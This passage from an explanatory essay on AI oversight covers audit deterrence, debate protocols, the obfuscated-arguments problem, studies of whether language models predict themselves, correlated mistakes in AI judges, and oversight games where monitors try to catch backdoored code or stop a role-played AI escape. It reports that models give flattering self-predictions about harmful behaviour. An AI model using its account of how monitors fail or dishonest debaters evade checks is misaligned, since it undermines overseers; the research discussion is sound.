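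Both sides know these probabilities, and better models would not change them. Players who share a reflective oracle would reach the same equilibrium. The table shows the effects of changing the game.

| Change | Audits | Violations | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| The penalty is 18 instead of 8 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| An audit costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 20% | 5% | 4% |
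| The overseer commits to auditing 21% of rounds | 21% | 0% | 0% |

A higher penalty slightly increases the number of undetected violations, because the overseer responds by auditing less. Audits that use fewer resources help, but commitment helps most. If the overseer commits to auditing a random 21 per cent of rounds, and the other system believes it, a violation has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.79 − 8 × 0.21 = −0.1, so the other system always complies. The overseer's average loss is then 0.21 per round, compared with 1 in the original equilibrium.

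*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies the same reasoning to training. An overseer with any method that sometimes detects a forbidden action can set a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. With a gain of 2 and a 1 per cent chance of detection, a penalty above 198 gives the action a negative average reward. The penalty deters a system only from actions that it identifies as forbidden, and only if it acts to increase its average reward. A single violation may do irreparable damage, so an overseer usually has reason to look also for checks that are more reliable and take fewer resources.

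### Checking without simulating

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 might take dozens of divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Many answers have no such short proof, but an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with limited computing power asks a powerful, untrusted prover random questions, can verify some of them.

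A verifier can become almost certain of something it can't see, without any model of how the prover sees it. Suppose a prover claims to a colour-blind verifier that two socks have different colours. The verifier shows both socks, hides them behind its back, swaps them or not depending on a coin flip, and asks the prover whether it swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover is always right. If the socks are identical, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with polynomial time can check the answer to any problem that a machine can solve with polynomial memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. However, the prover may need enormous computing power to answer the verifier's questions.

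Debate adds a second powerful system that looks for errors in the first one's argument. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complex for them to judge directly. Suppose one debater claims that a computation of a million steps gives a certain result. It states what the machine's memory contains halfway through, and the other debater picks the half it considers wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 halvings the judge has only one step to check. If the claim is false, an opponent that can follow the whole computation can always lead the judge to an error.

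*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains what can go wrong when the debaters' computing power is limited. Suppose a debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, and defends this by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. A fast test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, but there is no publicly known fast way to find its factors. The opponent knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which, so it loses the debate. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which also arose in earlier experiments with debate.

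A 2024 protocol called *doubly-efficient debate* avoids the problem by requiring the debater to write out its whole argument in steps a person could judge. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but the debate loses the advantage of examining only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debates but change the opponent's task. The protocol has four main steps:

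1. The *prover* answers a question and supports the answer with several subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim into further subclaims, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

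In each round, if the prover correctly identifies the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same amount.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can state that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. The original claim needs all ten, so it is certainly false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's probability for it is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to at most about 0.01. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, so it doesn't have to find the flaw.

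Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover can answer every subquestion and its argument is *stable*. They also prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward below a known limit, even if the argument is unstable.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of all studies support a drug, a quarter of those must be wrong before the majority disappears, so the claim that most studies support it is 4-stable. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims is only 100-stable, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each could make failure certain. The protocol may reject correct arguments that are less stable than it requires. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects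 an error in the first version's definition of stability.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Their bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The bound also grows as the prover's guaranteed reward shrinks. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. The estimator must lose less reward than that through its errors, which multiplies the bound by more than four million. The protocol improves on doubly-efficient debate only for arguments much more stable than arguments that depend on every subclaim.

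Oversight also depends on people judging the final claims correctly. The guarantees concern averages over many questions. Training succeeds if the prover is right on nearly all of them, so the prover could still make a rare and disastrous mistake. The proof also constructs the estimator after the prover's strategy is fixed, which gives the estimator the advantage of moving second.

### Advantages an overseer can have over an equal

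An overseer may have several advantages over a system of equal capability because of its role. If two copies of one system exchanged roles, they would exchange these advantages too.

| Advantage | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Testing copies of the system as often as needed | Seeing a one-in-a-million failure with 95% probability takes about 3 million runs |
| Choice of inputs | Asking random or especially difficult questions | Tests may differ from real use |
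| More time | Spending an hour on what took the other system a second | Some decisions can't wait |
| The second move | Judging an output before it takes effect | The overseer must recognise a bad output |
| Access to internals | Examining how the system reaches its outputs | Somebody must be able to interpret them |

An overseer can also gain time by using more workers. In Christiano's proposal of *iterated amplification*, a person oversees a system with the help of several copies of it. The copies could provide the larger budget that ascription universality requires, unless they collude.

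Access to a system's internals could remove the need for millions of test runs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to use a system's weights to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically, even if no test has produced such a failure. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than test runs do. The algorithm works out how the inputs are distributed after each layer in turn, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

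Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that random weights lack. Most cryptographers also believe that one can rewrite any program so that no efficient observer of the code can learn more from it than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden this well, inspecting its weights would not be enough. ARC therefore wants the overseer to watch the whole training process and record each new structure as it appears, an advantage that the system's peers would not normally have. The researcher concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure.

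## How well language models predict themselves and one another

Language models allow a direct test of how well similar systems can model each other. Researchers can ask one model what another would do, then run the second model and compare its behaviour with the prediction. They can also ask a model to predict its own behaviour. If it has *privileged access*, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks, it should predict itself better than a peer that is equally well informed about its behaviour.

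### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

The standard form of this test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict properties of their own answer to a given prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Models not trained for this task did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on sets of prompts that neither had seen.

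| Model predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples and found that more data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

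The self-trained models also learned to estimate how likely each answer was, although their training examples gave only the most likely answer to each prompt. On one task, training Llama on itself reduced the average error in these estimates from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while cross-training reduced it only to 21.3.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer in earlier layers and the requested property of that answer in later ones. A universal machine does something similar when it runs itself, and it needs similar extra computation. A network with a fixed number of layers can't complete its whole computation and then do more in the same pass, so the method should work only for answers the network computes in its earlier layers. Consistent with this explanation, the models could not predict the length of a long response, the sentiment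 of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story.

The advantage also disappeared on the more practical task of predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate about itself, and GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate about Llama.

### Privileged access or similarity

A model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of them differed only in their random initial parameters.

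Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which one was better English. With privileged access, a model's replies should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing further. Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't contradict that of Binder and colleagues, but it does offer another explanation for it.

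In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe the *features* of Llama-3.1-8B. Features are patterns in a model's internal numbers that each respond to a certain kind of input, such as the names of cities. The first column of scores shows how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions. The models also described Llama's whole internal state, which their training did not cover, and the second column shows how well those descriptions predicted when that state would recur. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

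| Model that writes the descriptions | Features | Whole internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence of privileged access. But the predecessor did as well as the model itself, so a family of similar networks seems to share the advantage. Part of the advantage may come from sharing an internal format, since the larger relative scored only 63.9 on features until Li and colleagues trained a translation from the small model's internal numbers to the larger model's.

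*Privileged access* can also mean more than accurate prediction. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, and found that two popular tests don't establish this. In the first test, a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well. In the second, a model reports whether someone has tampered with its internal states, but four open models often reported tampering when Singh and colleagues had only given them an unusual prompt.

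*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but it doesn't take this as proof that they are aware of their own processing. Self-simulation would be enough for closure, since a universal machine can run its own program without being aware of itself.

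*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict its behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and that they help more than explanations by models from other families. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment by Song and others on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

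### Newer models and more realistic behaviour

Predicting the second character of an answer has little practical use, so later studies turned to behaviour that an overseer might care about. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The task is to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

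Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access. Training improved the predictions, but even afterward, neither Qwen3-8B nor the much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted itself clearly better than Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it, though Claude had no special training and saw only the conversation.

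They also gave Opus three tools for reading a target model's internal states. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the same was true when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. Access to internals is one of an overseer's main potential advantages over a peer, but here it had no measurable value. (The tools could only read. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter the internal states, because these come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.)

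*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest test, covering six small and medium-sized models and three near the frontier at the time: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In nine evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure in different academic subjects. They then correlated these rates with predictions from several sources. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they are unrelated.

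| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

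A model's answers about itself predicted other models' behaviour (average correlation 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own peculiarities. The models' answers about themselves were also flattering. When given a description and asked about harmful behaviour, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

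The frontier models weren't clearly better predictors than the smaller models. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, their correlation was 0.36 when they saw the exact questions, against 0.32 for the smaller ones. The data don't rule out a small improvement, but any improvement applied equally to predictions about themselves and about other models.

Other models' behaviour is a good predictor of a model's own behaviour only where models behave alike. In a test of academic knowledge, about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the individual model, because all the models found the same subjects hard. In tests of whether agents follow a policy, the share was as high as 97 per cent. On one of these tests, a model's behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with other models' behaviour and 0.11 with its own predictions, so neither predicted it well.

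Whether similarity or capability matters more for predicting a model seems to depend on the task. Similarity matters most for details specific to a particular network, such as the next character it outputs or its internal features. On these, a much stronger unrelated model can do worse than a weak related one. When the cause of the behaviour is visible in the text, a capable unrelated model predicts the behaviour as well as the model itself does.

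### Shared mistakes and biased judges

Similarity may help a model predict a peer, but it makes the model a worse judge of that peer's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure the similarity of two models by how far their answers to multiple-choice questions agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

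Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if each model kept its accuracy but made its mistakes independently of the other. If two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for correct answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 for wrong ones, or about 0.65. The last column assumes that one of the models judges the other and rejects every answer that differs from its own.

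| Where the two models go wrong | Observed agreement | Similarity | Mistakes the judge catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.42 | 20 of 20 |
| Different questions | 0.60 | −0.15 | 20 of 20, but it also rejects 20 correct answers |

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because the judges were fairly accurate and accurate models resemble one another. But after controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model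 from the same family, as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

Differences between models also help when one model trains another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on data labelled by weak ones. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, exceeding the weak models' 79.2 per cent. They gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed most from the weak models'.

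This source of independence may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even on a measure that corrects for accuracy. The models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. But if the trend continues, an overseer as capable as the system it judges will increasingly miss the same mistakes as that system, even if different companies built them.

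### Oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between the overseer and the model it oversees, and measured who wins. They took each model's general strength from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The site turns the votes into *Elo ratings*, which were first used in chess. A player rated d points below the opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), which is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal and 9 per cent when the gap is 400.

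Engels and colleagues had models play four games in every pairing of overseer and opponent. For each game, they used the results to give each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then fitted lines relating these ratings to general strength.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains if both sides become equally stronger | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
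| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden opponent | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must detect whether a program has a hidden flaw | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Two models of equal general strength can have unequal odds of winning, because overseeing and opposing require different skills. In Backdoor Code, the reviewer has the advantage when both models are weak, and the opponent does when both are strong. In the other three games, greater general strength raises a model's rating as an overseer more than its rating as an opponent. The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

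The last column gives the success rate for a whole chain of oversight with the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues assume that a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and that every step must succeed. Longer chains help only if overseers have an advantage over opponents of equal general strength. Suppose the gap is 400 points and each point of general strength adds one point of skill in either role. If overseers have a 400-point advantage at equal strength, a single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time and a chain of two steps succeeds 58 per cent of the time. If they have no advantage, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and a chain of two steps succeeds 6 per cent of the time.

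The numbers are rough. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so any figure for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The models were also instructed to play an adversary, which may differ from being trained to act as one.

### Predicting a target that changes

Most of these experiments hold the target's behaviour fixed, but a few let it change. Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed many of its answers, even to prompts outside the new training data. Although the further training included no examples of self-prediction, the model's predictions partly kept up with the change. On prompts outside the new training data, they matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7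 per cent.

Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is learning to predict, because the same weights produce both the predictions and the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and Self-AIXI's designers faced the same circularity. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of how readily those models answered yes to various kinds of question. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour but only 0.85 with its new behaviour. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour changed less, and its predictions fitted the old and new behaviour about equally well, at 0.94 and 0.95, so it had nearly reached a fixed point after one round of training.

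*Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines how accurate the training data must be when a model's behaviour changes during training. After every training step, the experiment generated new examples for Qwen3-8B and controlled what share of them agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70 per cent agreed, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour rather than its original one. When 60 per cent or less agreed, the explanations stopped matching either.

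In these three experiments, the target changes as a side effect of training and never reacts to a prediction, so the results don't show how well a model could predict a contrarian. They also can't establish closure, which concerns every member of a class, because they are averages over tasks that the researchers chose. Poor results don't refute closure either, since training may fail to find an accurate model that the network could represent.

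The oversight games come closer to the adaptive case, because the players in Mafia and Wargames respond to each other over several turns. But the scores record who won, not how well either side predicted the other, and a good prediction need not help a player win. In one game of Mafia where Gemini 2.0 Flash played every role, a villager tried to identify the hidden opponent by imagining what it would do in the opponent's place, and concluded that it would be doing "exactly what I'm doing now".
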